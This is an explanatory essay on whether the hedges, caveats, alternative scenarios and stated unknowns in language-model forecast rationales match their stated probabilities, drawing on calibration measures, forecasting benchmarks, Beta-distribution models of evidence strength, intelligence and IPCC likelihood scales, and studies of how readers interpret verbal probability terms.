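# Do hedges, alternative scenarios and stated unknowns in language-model forecasts match the stated probabilities?

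## Forecasts in words and numbers, and what it means for one to track the other

A large language model that forecasts an event usually gives a probability and a written rationale. Anyone can score the probability once the outcome is known, but the rationale is harder to use. It may contain words such as "probably", conditions on the forecast, alternative scenarios and admissions of missing information, and readers may take these as signs of how certain the forecast is. These signs are useful only if they vary with the stated probability, with whatever confidence the model has apart from what it states, or with what happens in the world.

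### A sample forecast

Suppose a model receives the question "Will the Harwick road bridge reopen to traffic before 1 March?" and answers as follows (both the bridge and the answer are invented):

> Probability: 80%. The bridge will probably reopen in mid-February, because the contractor has met every deadline so far. That assumes the crane operators do not strike again. If inspectors find cracks in the northern piers, repairs would push the reopening into April. The city has not published the January load test, so I do not know whether the new deck passed it.

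| Words in the forecast | Kind of statement | What makes it one |
|---|---|---|
| "probably" | Hedge | It weakens a claim |
| "That assumes the crane operators do not strike again" | Caveat | It limits the forecast or makes it conditional |
| "If inspectors find cracks in the northern piers, repairs would push the opening into April" | Alternative scenario | It describes a course of events other than the one the forecast treats as most likely |
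| "I do not know whether the new deck passed it" | Stated unknown | It names a fact the model lacks and that bears on the forecast |

Real rationales look much like this. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, reprints a forecast in which a system from the company FutureSearch gave a 7% chance of US respiratory infections halving by 2040. The explanation describes public adoption as "a wildcard" and mentions that nobody in the US routinely counts colds. The only route to a halving that it describes is AI greatly accelerating science.

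Some of this prose is there because the prompt asks for it. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI bots, has published the prompt its own bots use. Before giving a probability, the model must write down the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in No and a scenario that ends in Yes. A forecast from one of these bots should therefore contain an alternative scenario whether the probability is 2% or 50%, so readers can't infer the probability from the presence of one.

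Counting uncertain-sounding words would not distinguish the four kinds of statement. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a paper on inflation forecasts, uses lists of 21 hedging terms and 11 certainty terms to score written justifications. The score is the number of hedging terms minus the number of certainty terms, per 1,000 words. The hedging list includes "if", "whether" and "scenario", but not "probably". In the 60 words of prose about the bridge, the method counts only "if" and "whether", which gives 2/60 × 1,000, or about 33. It misses the passage's only hedge and its caveat, and it counts the alternative scenario and the stated unknown as hedging.

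### Wording, stated number, internal confidence and outcome

In the bridge example, the wording is the prose, the stated number is 80%, and the outcome is whether traffic crosses before 1 March. Internal confidence is researchers' estimate of how sure the model is, made without asking it. Studies compare different pairs of these four things, and a result about one pair does not carry over to another. For example, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) splits a response into single assertions, has a second model judge how decisive each one sounds, and checks each against further responses to the same prompt. This method compares wording with internal confidence (faithful calibration) and does not use the outcome.

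A stated number such as "80% confident" can also mean several things. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, ask for an answer and, separately, a confidence in that answer. For a yes/no question, "No" with 93% confidence converts to a 7% forecast probability of "Yes". Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, estimate the uncertainty about the forecast probability itself. They also explain why results from question answering don't transfer straightforwardly to forecasting. A perfect system would answer every arithmetic question with confidence 1.0, but some events are partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would have to give them probabilities between 0 and 1.

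The simplest way to estimate internal confidence is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, on 296 questions that call for a short phrase rather than a yes or no. They drew ten answers per question at each of ten temperatures (the setting that controls how random the word choice is) and measured the share of answers in the largest matching group. They describe the model as stable but overconfident across these settings, meaning that its stated confidence was higher than its accuracy justified. Agreement is a rough measure of confidence, because a higher temperature can by itself make answers differ.

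Agreement between repeated yes/no forecasts measures how stable the answer is, not how likely the event is. A model that gives an event a 60% chance in all ten runs, and says "yes" each time, shows perfect agreement even though its forecast is close to 50%.

The other common route goes through token probabilities. A model writes in small units called tokens, each a word or part of one, and computes a probability for every candidate token before it picks one. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) averages the probabilities of the tokens that end up in the model's answer to a forecasting question. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 would score (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3, or 0.8. The paper sets the result beside a rating from 1 to 10 that the model states outright. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning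 Models* (2026) reads the probabilities at a different spot, the first digit after the decimal point of the confidence figure, and averages over all ten digits:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

If a model puts probability 0.5 on 7 as the first digit, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 9, then $c$ = 0.82, although the model is most likely to print a number in the seventies. Another method, P(True), asks the model to judge its own answer and uses the probability of the word "True" as the confidence.

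These estimates can differ greatly from the stated number. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of question answering rather than forecasting, the token probabilities of the answer explained only 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence. Random noise in the stated figures is probably not the main reason, since they were fairly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.63 between runs. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether such estimates or the stated numbers are better calibrated, and shows that the result can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. A claim that a model's words match its internal confidence therefore applies only to the particular estimate used.

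### Calibration, the Brier score and how well current models forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. The Brier score measures error more broadly. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

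Lower is better. The 80% forecast for the bridge costs 0.04 if the bridge reopens in time and 0.64 if it does not.

Three hypothetical forecasters, Anna, Ben and Cara, answer the same ten questions, five of which end in Yes. Anna says 50% every time. Ben says 80% on five questions, four of which end in Yes, and 20% on the other five, one of which ends in Yes. Cara says 95% where Ben says 80%, and 5% where he says 20%.

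| Forecaster | Probabilities | Gap between forecast and frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% on all ten | 0 points | 0.250 |
| Ben | 80% and 20% | 0 points | 0.160 |
| Cara | 95% and 5% | 15 points | 0.183 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Cara's do, so she scores better even though she is overconfident. A standard decomposition expresses the score as reliability (the calibration error) minus resolution (how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not) plus uncertainty (how evenly the outcomes divide). Cara's score is 0.0225 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.1825.

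*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) applies these measures to a sample of 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The models saw only the question, with no news or market price. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a small improvement on the roughly 0.216 they would have scored by always giving the overall rate of Yes outcomes. For the Opus model whose score the paper decomposes, calibration error adds just 0.012 and resolution subtracts only 0.034, so its forecasts were roughly calibrated but not very informative. The study does not compare the models with market prices or human experts, and Anthropic has since replaced all four models.

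Systems that can search for news do far better. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the margin was about 20 points. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

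The comparison with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, is more contested. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, describes several systems as statistically indistinguishable from them on the institute's benchmark. The institute acknowledges that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the age of those forecasts its main objection and adds that the humans worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally help them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is still valid. Dominus (2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecaster median, reliably beat the market price that the benchmark had supplied. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*,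 from November, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems. It also reports that experts still consider AI weaker than top superforecasters on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?").

The best systems are roughly level with strong humans on ordinary short-term questions, so any information in their prose has to improve on a probability that is already good. The way these systems work also weakens the link between the prose and the probability. The top system on ForecastBench combines forecasts from several models and has a further model analyse their reasoning before it gives a final figure. The bot that won the spring Metaculus tournament aggregates over multiple runs. The rationale from any single run may therefore explain a different number from the one the system submits.

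### Distance from 50%

Forecasts of 3% and 97% are equally firm. In both, one outcome is almost certain, so a writer has no more reason to hedge one forecast than the other. The natural measure of firmness for a yes/no forecast is therefore its distance from 50%, $|p - 0.5|$, which is 47 points for both. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) uses an equivalent measure, defining confidence as the model's probability for the most likely outcome. This is 50% plus the distance, or 97% for both forecasts.

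The choice of measure can decide the result of a study. Suppose a model gives five forecasts and its rationales contain these numbers of hedges per 100 words:

| Forecast probability | 3% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 50%, in points | 47 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 47 |
| Hedges per 100 words | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The correlation between hedging and the raw probability is exactly zero, because hedging rises as the probability approaches 50% and falls symmetrically above it. The correlation between hedging and distance from 50% is −0.996. A researcher who looked only at the raw probability would conclude that hedging is unrelated to it, even though the probability almost completely determines the amount of hedging.

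Lopsided question sets cause a different mistake. If most forecasts lie below 50%, as they will when most of the events are unlikely, a higher probability usually means a less firm forecast. Hedging will then rise with the raw probability, and the model will seem to hedge more about likely events. The three forecasts from 3% to 50% in the table show this pattern when taken alone.

### Three meanings of "track"

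The claim that a forecast's words track its number may mean only that hedging increases as the stated probability nears 50%. This can be tested by correlating the amount of hedging with the distance from 50%. Because the test checks only order, a model can pass it with wording that is too strong throughout, such as "almost certainly" at 70% and "certainly" at 90%. More hedging near 50% is also not always appropriate. A 50% forecast for a fair coin needs no hedge, because the need for one there depends on the strength of evidence, the amount of information behind the probability.

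In a stricter sense, the words track the stated probability only if they imply the same number. Testing this requires translating words into numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that hedges in different responses can't be compared until someone maps them onto a scale, where "I am not very sure" might become 0.3. The result depends heavily on whose reading of the words the study uses. If readers take "probably" to mean 80%, it matches the number in the bridge forecast exactly, but if they take it to mean 70%, it is ten points too low. Even an exact match doesn't show that forecasts are accurate, because a model could write "probably" and "80%" about a hundred events of which only fifty happen.

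In the last meaning, the words and the number both match what happens. For the number, this is calibration. For the words, a researcher can collect every event that the model called probable and count how many occurred, without translating "probable" into a number.

Only this comparison can show whether the prose adds information beyond the stated probability. For example, a hundred forecasts might all state 80%, and eighty of the events might happen, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of the rationales contain a stated unknown, and the events happen in 70% of those cases and 90% of the others. The unknowns cannot be tracking the stated probability, because it is the same in every case, but a reader could use them to adjust each forecast to 70% or 90%, which would lower the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15.

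## Probability and strength of evidence

An 80% forecast can rest on years of records or on little more than a guess, and readers can learn which only from the prose. A forecast therefore need not sound less uncertain the further its probability is from 50%.

### The argument for hedging less away from 50%

The assumption rests on a short argument:

1. Hedges, caveats, alternative scenarios and stated unknowns express uncertainty.
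2. Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%.
3. A forecast should express as much uncertainty as the forecaster has.
4. So a forecast should contain fewer of these expressions the further its probability lies from 50%.

Uncertainty peaks at 50% if "uncertainty" means doubt about the outcome. The variance of a yes/no outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.0475 at 5%. But the opening premise also counts doubt about the probability itself as uncertainty. "The bridge will probably reopen" expresses the first kind of doubt. "I do not know whether the new deck passed the load test" is an example of the second, because it gives a reason to doubt that 80% is the right probability of reopening. The argument doesn't show that doubt about the probability also peaks at 50%, so its conclusion holds only for words like "probably", which describe how likely the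 outcome is.

Researchers often use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for a similar distinction, but not consistently. For Dai and colleagues, aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the event itself, and epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more information could reduce. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also counts ambiguity in the question as aleatoric. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) calls a wrong answer "epistemic" if the model's reasoning shows no doubt and "aleatoric" if it hedges. If a model admits to guessing because it lacks a fact, and guesses wrong, the error would count as aleatoric, although a missing fact is a standard example of epistemic uncertainty.

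### A coin, an urn and two volcanoes

A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair has all the relevant information and still gives heads a 50% probability. A yes/no outcome can't be more uncertain than that, but the forecaster has no missing facts to mention.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment compares bets that seem to have the same 50% chance of winning but rest on different amounts of knowledge. In the version that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reprints, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, so they seem to give red a 50% chance in both. Yet they tend to prefer betting on the urn with the known mix, whichever colour wins. No single probability can explain this, because preferring the known urn for a bet on red implies that red has less than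 a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and preferring it for a bet on black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) traces the distinction between known and unknown probabilities back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921 and describes many experiments that have found the same behaviour.

Language models also tend to prefer known odds to unknown ones. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn of 50 balls with an unspecified mix, for the same prize. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. They evidently respond to the difference, at least when the question makes it this obvious. But the experiment measured choices between gambles, and the urns are a textbook example that probably appeared in the models' training data,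 so the result doesn't show that they would mention it when an ordinary forecast is based on little evidence.

A forecaster can also be very unsure of a probability that is far from 50%. Suppose two hypothetical volcanoes each have a 5% chance of erupting this year. The first has erupted in 50 of the last 1,000 years, with no pattern. Nobody has studied the second, but nine in ten volcanoes of its type are extinct and the rest erupt every other year on average, so its chance is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. A survey of the second volcano would raise the forecast to 50% if it found the volcano active, or lower it to zero if it found it extinct. Another year of records for the first volcano would hardly change its forecast.

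| Case | Probability | Doubt about the outcome | Doubt about the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | Greatest possible | None |
| Urn with an unknown mix | 50% | Greatest possible | Large |
| Volcano with long records | 5% | Small | Small |
| Unstudied volcano | 5% | Small | Large |

A good rationale would call an eruption very unlikely in both volcano forecasts, but only the forecast for the unstudied volcano also needs a stated unknown. A researcher who counted all uncertainty language together might well find more of it in that forecast than in the coin forecast, and would then wrongly conclude that the wording didn't match the stated probability.

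### The same probability with more and less evidence

The Beta distribution makes the difference measurable. It describes how plausible each possible chance of an event is, using two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that behave like counts of past successes and failures. Its mean $m$ is the probability that the forecaster should state, and its standard deviation measures doubt about that probability:

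$$m = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{\alpha+\beta+1}}$$

Beta(50, 50) represents about as much evidence as 100 coin flips, half of them heads. Under Beta(1, 1), every chance between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, which is close to Ellsberg's unknown urn if every mix of balls is equally likely. In Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$), each new success adds 1 to $\alpha$ and each new failure adds 1 to $\beta$.

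| | Beta(50, 50) | Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Mean after one success | 51/101, or about 0.505 | 2/3, or about 0.667 |
| Chance that the next two trials both succeed | 0.252 | 0.333 |

A single success moves the well-supported forecast by half a percentage point and the poorly supported one by almost 17. In general, a success raises the mean $m$ by $(1-m)/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. The total $\alpha+\beta$ therefore measures the strength of evidence, and the mean alone does not determine it.

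The variance of the next outcome is 0.25 under both Beta(50, 50) and Beta(1, 1), and it combines randomness in the outcome with doubt about the probability. Under Beta(50, 50), randomness contributes 0.2475 and doubt about the probability 0.0025. Under Beta(1, 1), they contribute 0.1667 and 0.0833. The total already includes doubt about the probability, so a forecaster who moves a 50% forecast because of that doubt counts it twice.

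The argument for hedging less when a forecast is far from 50% is partly right, because a mean near 0 or 1 limits how widely the possible chances can spread. But the limit is loose. A beta distribution with a mean of 5% and $\alpha+\beta$ = 2 has a standard deviation of 0.13, more than twice that of Beta(50, 50), whose mean is 50%.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that someone facing Ellsberg's urn knows the full range of possible mixes. Forecasts about war, health or the economy are harder, because every model the forecaster considers may be wrong in ways nobody can list beforehand. A Beta distribution can't represent this kind of error, so it may understate how far a forecast could move.

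### Keynes on the weight of evidence

John Maynard Keynes drew the same distinction in "The Weight of Arguments", a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921). He wrote that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always increases the "weight" of the argument, because it gives the conclusion a more substantial basis. He was cautious about measuring weight and thought that people could compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases.

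*Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* (Peden, 2018) defines weight as the quantity of relevant evidence and reports that there is still no accepted way to measure it. Peden defends a proposal by the philosopher Henry Kyburg to measure weight by how imprecise the probability is, and uses this to answer Karl Popper's "paradox of ideal evidence". In Popper's example, someone calls a coin 50% likely to land heads before testing it, and still does after a very long series of flips has come out half heads. The flips seem to have changed nothing if only the probability can change, but they have greatly increased the weight if it is treated as a separate quantity.

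More evidence can increase doubt about a probability. For example, a forecaster's belief about a probability might follow a Beta(1, 19) distribution, which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. After one surprising success, it becomes Beta(2, 19), with a mean of 9.5% and a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. A rationale that mentions more unknowns after a piece of news may therefore be sensible.

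Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, proposes a forecast format that includes a measure of ignorance. The paper compares a statistician who gives a coin even odds after 100 flips with a pundit who gives even odds for a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Both state the same probability, but the statistician has more evidence for it. In Lawson's format, the forecaster rates how possible each outcome is from 0 to 1, and the ratings don't need to add up to 1. The gap between the highest rating and 1 measures ignorance. For instance, one storm forecast rates its best-supported category at 0.75, which leaves an ignorance of 0.25, while another rates two categories at 0.5 and none higher, which leaves 0.5. The ratings therefore show ignorance that a probability alone doesn't, but they are not frequencies, so checking them against outcomes requires a separate set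 of scores.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence and climate reports

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets the rules for US intelligence reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) ask their human experts to describe likelihood and strength of evidence separately. The IPCC has used the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) for this.

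| | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%) | Seven overlapping bands, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%) |
| Confidence | Usually low, moderate or high | Five levels, from very low to very high |
| Basis for confidence | Reasoning, quantity and quality of sources, understanding of the topic | Type, amount, quality and consistency of evidence, and agreement |
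| Using both | In separate sentences | Usually one or the other |

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) forbid analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. They also tell analysts to name the causes of uncertainty, such as gaps in knowledge, and, where appropriate, the signs that would change their level of uncertainty. Analysts should examine alternatives especially carefully when a judgement is very uncertain or when an unlikely event would have serious effects. This is another reason not to shorten the discussion automatically when a probability is low, since a 2% chance of a war may deserve more discussion than a 50% chance of a minor reshuffle.

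Probability and confidence have proved difficult to separate in practice. Sherman Kent's 1964 essay on probability words did not discuss confidence. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability that a judgement was valid and letters for confidence in the sources, but then dropped the experiment. In a 2019 paper that became public five years later, the National Intelligence University (2024) argues that the same factors often determine both ratings, that agencies define confidence differently and that analysts seem to default to "moderate". It calls the two scales "separate but not separable". For example, it says that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" makes sense with moderate confidence, but that "almost certainly" with low confidence does not.

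That verdict is right for the invasion but not for every extreme probability. Invasions are rare, so only strong evidence could justify near-certainty that one will happen tomorrow. But a base rate alone can justify near-certainty that a rare event will not happen, so "almost certainly will not erupt" and "low confidence" are both appropriate for the unstudied volcano. A coder should therefore check whether a forecast follows the base rate or departs from it before calling low confidence inconsistent with an extreme probability.

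In their guidance for IPCC authors, Mastrandrea and colleagues advise against using "about as likely as not", the term for 33–66%, to express a lack of knowledge. Authors who lack knowledge should instead describe the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement (low, medium or high), without giving a probability. They should normally give a probability for an event only when they have high or very high confidence, and they then needn't state the confidence. They should never interpret confidence as a probability.

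The note was partly a response to inconsistency in the previous assessment, where one working group mainly used likelihood while another mixed likelihood and confidence, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017). According to critics cited in *Confident, likely, or both?*, the next assessment still applied the guidance inconsistently, and the distinctions between the guidance's scales remained unclear.

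Unlike IPCC authors, language models that forecast usually can't withhold a number. Dai and colleagues, for example, instructed the model to give a probability "under all circumstances" and to use the base rate if it could not answer. A 5% based on careful research then looks the same as a 5% base rate given because the model had no idea, unless the rationale shows which it is.

### Whether a single probability is enough

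For a one-off bet, a single probability arguably contains all the uncertainty that matters. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the next ball is red. With the known urn, it is worth $50 on average. With the unknown urn, it would be worth only $10 if the urn held 10 red balls, but 90 red balls are just as plausible and would make it worth $90, so the average is again $50. In general, the chance of the event is the mean of the possible chances, and their spread drops out:

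$$P(\text{yes}) = \int_0^1 p\,f(p)\,dp = E[p]$$

On this view, avoiding the unknown urn is a mistake. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) describes ambiguity aversion as a bias that can stop people from choosing the option with the highest expected value. Someone who prefers a $100 ticket on the known urn to a $105 ticket on the unknown one gives up $2.50 on average. A bettor who suspects that the unknown urn contains mostly the wrong colour can choose a colour by flipping a fair coin, which makes the chance of winning 50% whatever the mix.

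Scores based on outcomes ignore the spread for the same reason. Dai and colleagues point out that Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6 and receive the same score from a single outcome. They confirmed the problem with 30,000 simulated questions, each with one outcome. A network trained only on the outcomes estimated the average probabilities roughly but got the spreads badly wrong. Where the true distribution was Beta(5, 5), it estimated Beta(0.6, 0.8). When they added simulated human forecasts to its training, it estimated Beta(4.5, 5.0).

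However, few decisions consist of a single bet with no chance to learn anything first. Suppose the bettor can see one ball drawn from the urn and put back before choosing a colour for the $100 ticket. Betting on the colour drawn wins about two thirds of the time with the unknown urn, so seeing the ball is worth about $17. For someone whose beliefs follow Beta(50, 50), it is worth about 50 cents. Strength of evidence therefore affects whether to wait or pay for more research, even when it makes no difference to a bet placed now. It also affects the probability that two linked events both happen. If the events share the same unknown chance, that probability is 33% under Beta(1, 1), but a reader who treated them as separate coin flips would say 25%.

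If a model's forecast is 80% and already accounts properly for the missing load test, a reader who must make a one-off bet today should still use 80%. The reader can learn from the stated unknown that the forecast could change a lot once the test results come out. Lowering the 80% because of that unknown makes sense only if past forecasts show that the model doesn't allow enough for such unknowns.

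### Asking models how confident they are in a probability

Dai and colleagues tested whether models can supply this second piece of information. They collected 11,355 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and kept 1,614 for testing, all of which resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. Seven older models gave forecasts. In one version of the prompt, the model wrote a rationale and a probability, then rated its confidence *in that probability* from 0 to 1.

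The researchers compared this with their own method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, a small language model with about a billion parameters. It reads the question and another model's forecast and produces a mixture of five Beta distributions. The mean of the mixture is the corrected forecast, and its variance is the estimated uncertainty about that probability. The calibrator learned from outcomes and from human forecasts, using how widely people's forecasts differed on Metaculus questions and how much the market price moved over time on Polymarket questions. Price movement is close to what strength of evidence means here, but disagreement is a less direct sign of it because a crowd can agree on a guess.

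| Model | Brier score of stated forecast | Brier score after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.158 | 0.133 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.169 | 0.136 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.170 | 0.135 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.174 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.185 | 0.137 |

The calibrator improved every model's forecasts, but the uncalibrated forecasts were poor. Because 83% of the test questions resolved No, always forecasting 17% would have scored about 0.141 (lower is better), beating all seven models without the calibrator. The human crowd scored 0.061.

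The researchers tested the measures of doubt by ranking the forecasts by each one and checking whether the Brier score rose with it. Stated confidence was noisy and had no dependable relation to error. Variation between repeated forecasts tracked error better, but it separated the most uncertain forecasts poorly. The calibrator's variance rose consistently with error for all the models. Stated confidence may do poorly partly because models use so little of the scale. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models' stated confidence falls mostly between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, although that finding does not concern confidence in a forecast probability.

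The test is also less damaging to stated confidence than it looks, because it mixes the two kinds of doubt. If the true chance of an event is $p^*$ and the forecast is $\hat p$, the expected Brier score is

$$p^*(1-p^*) + (\hat p - p^*)^2$$

Only the second term depends on how good the probability is. A model that forecasts 50% for a fair coin with full confidence gets a Brier score of 0.25, while one that forecasts 5% for the unstudied volcano with low confidence has an expected score of about 0.05. The more confident forecast has the larger error, even though the first answer is perfect and the second is also good. Honest answers to this prompt could therefore produce the kind of weak relation that the researchers found.

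The calibrator's success needs a similar qualification, because ranking forecasts by variance may largely rank them by distance from 50%. For a given amount of evidence, the variance of a Beta distribution is largest at 50%, which is also where the expected Brier score of a good forecast is largest. The study doesn't compare the errors of forecasts that share a stated probability, or how far they moved when news arrived, so it doesn't show whether either measure adds information to the probability itself.

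One smaller experiment in the study tested whether the prose adds information by giving the calibrator the full rationale as well as the forecast. The Brier score barely changed, going from 0.126 to 0.125 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.136 to 0.137 for Llama 3.3 70B. The experiment compared both the wording and the stated number with outcomes on real forecasting questions. But a calibrator this small may have missed information in the text, and the researchers did not code the rationales for caveats or stated unknowns.

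## What hedging words mean as numbers

Whether "probably" matches the 80% in the bridge forecast depends on the reader. Readers agree closely on the probability conveyed by a few phrases but hardly at all on others, which limits how precisely anyone can compare a hedge with a stated probability.

### Sherman Kent's scale

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board behind the estimate, what odds the board meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

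Kent and a colleague tried to fix the problem with a table. They first took 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that neither the evidence nor the readers could support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five phrases:

| Phrase | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
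| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

In Kent's table, "likely" and "we believe" are synonyms of "probable", and "unlikely" is a synonym of "probably not". The table has no phrase for a 15% chance. Even Kent did not follow it exactly. In his note to readers, he explained "unlikely" as about one chance in four.

Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he forbade modifying it with words such as "serious". A writer who uses "possible" this way is giving no estimate, so a researcher who converts it to 50% invents one. Kent conceded that people also use the word for low odds, meaning below 20%, 30% or 40%.

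Kent also noticed that the probabilities of combined hedges shouldn't be multiplied. If "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, multiplying them would make "we believe it is likely" mean about 56% (0.75 × 0.75). Kent called this ridiculous, because writers usually add "we believe" out of modesty and don't intend to change the odds. Someone who counts hedges would find two in that phrase and might take it for a weaker forecast than "it is likely".

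### How far readers agree

Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They gave a number for each of 41 phrases, or marked the phrase as impossible to quantify. Wark counted a phrase as having a consensus if at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most frequent answer. The analysts' answers included these:

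| Phrase | Most frequent answer | Share within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

The policy officers often chose somewhat lower numbers than the analysts. Putting phrases into sentences made little difference to the most frequent answers, but it could reduce agreement. For "probably will" on its own, the most frequent answer was 80%, and 85% of analysts were close to it. For a sentence that added a caveat ("Barring ... the economy will probably continue"), the most frequent answer was also 80%, but only 71% were close to it. One example isn't enough to conclude that caveats generally reduce agreement, but it is a reason to code a caveat separately from the hedge beside it.

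When a respondent marked several adjacent numbers, Wark recorded the average, which also hid some vagueness. Someone who thought "possible" could mean anything from 10% to 90% was recorded as answering 50%. A phrase can therefore be vague to a single reader as well as mean different things to different readers.

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pools 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018. Its average readings for 35 phrases run from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50%. For 29 of the phrases, results differed between studies by much more than chance would explain. The review cites one study in which individual readings of "likely" ran from 50% to 95%. It also cites evidence that each person uses the phrases fairly consistently, and that British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked them in a similar order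 but gave them quite different numbers.

The average meaning readers give a phrase can be estimated precisely even when they disagree. If 50 readers take a phrase to mean 60% and 50 take it to mean 80%, the average is 70% with a standard error of one percentage point, but nobody reads the phrase as 70%. Small error bars around the average therefore don't justify treating the phrase as a single probability.

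*Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a systematic review, found five terms that both laypeople and health professionals interpreted reliably. Official scales could extend this agreement to more phrases, but only if readers use them. *Verbal Probabilities (2019)*, an experiment with 924 people on ways of presenting the US intelligence scale, begins by noting that people often ignore such guidelines.

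### Phrases that point in opposite directions

"There is a chance that the bridge will reopen" and "it is doubtful that the bridge will reopen" could both describe a 30% forecast. The first draws attention to reasons it might reopen, and the second to reasons it might not. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this property directionality. In one of their experiments, people recommended a medical treatment much more often when it had "some possibility" of helping than when its success was "quite uncertain", although the two phrases suggested about the same probability.

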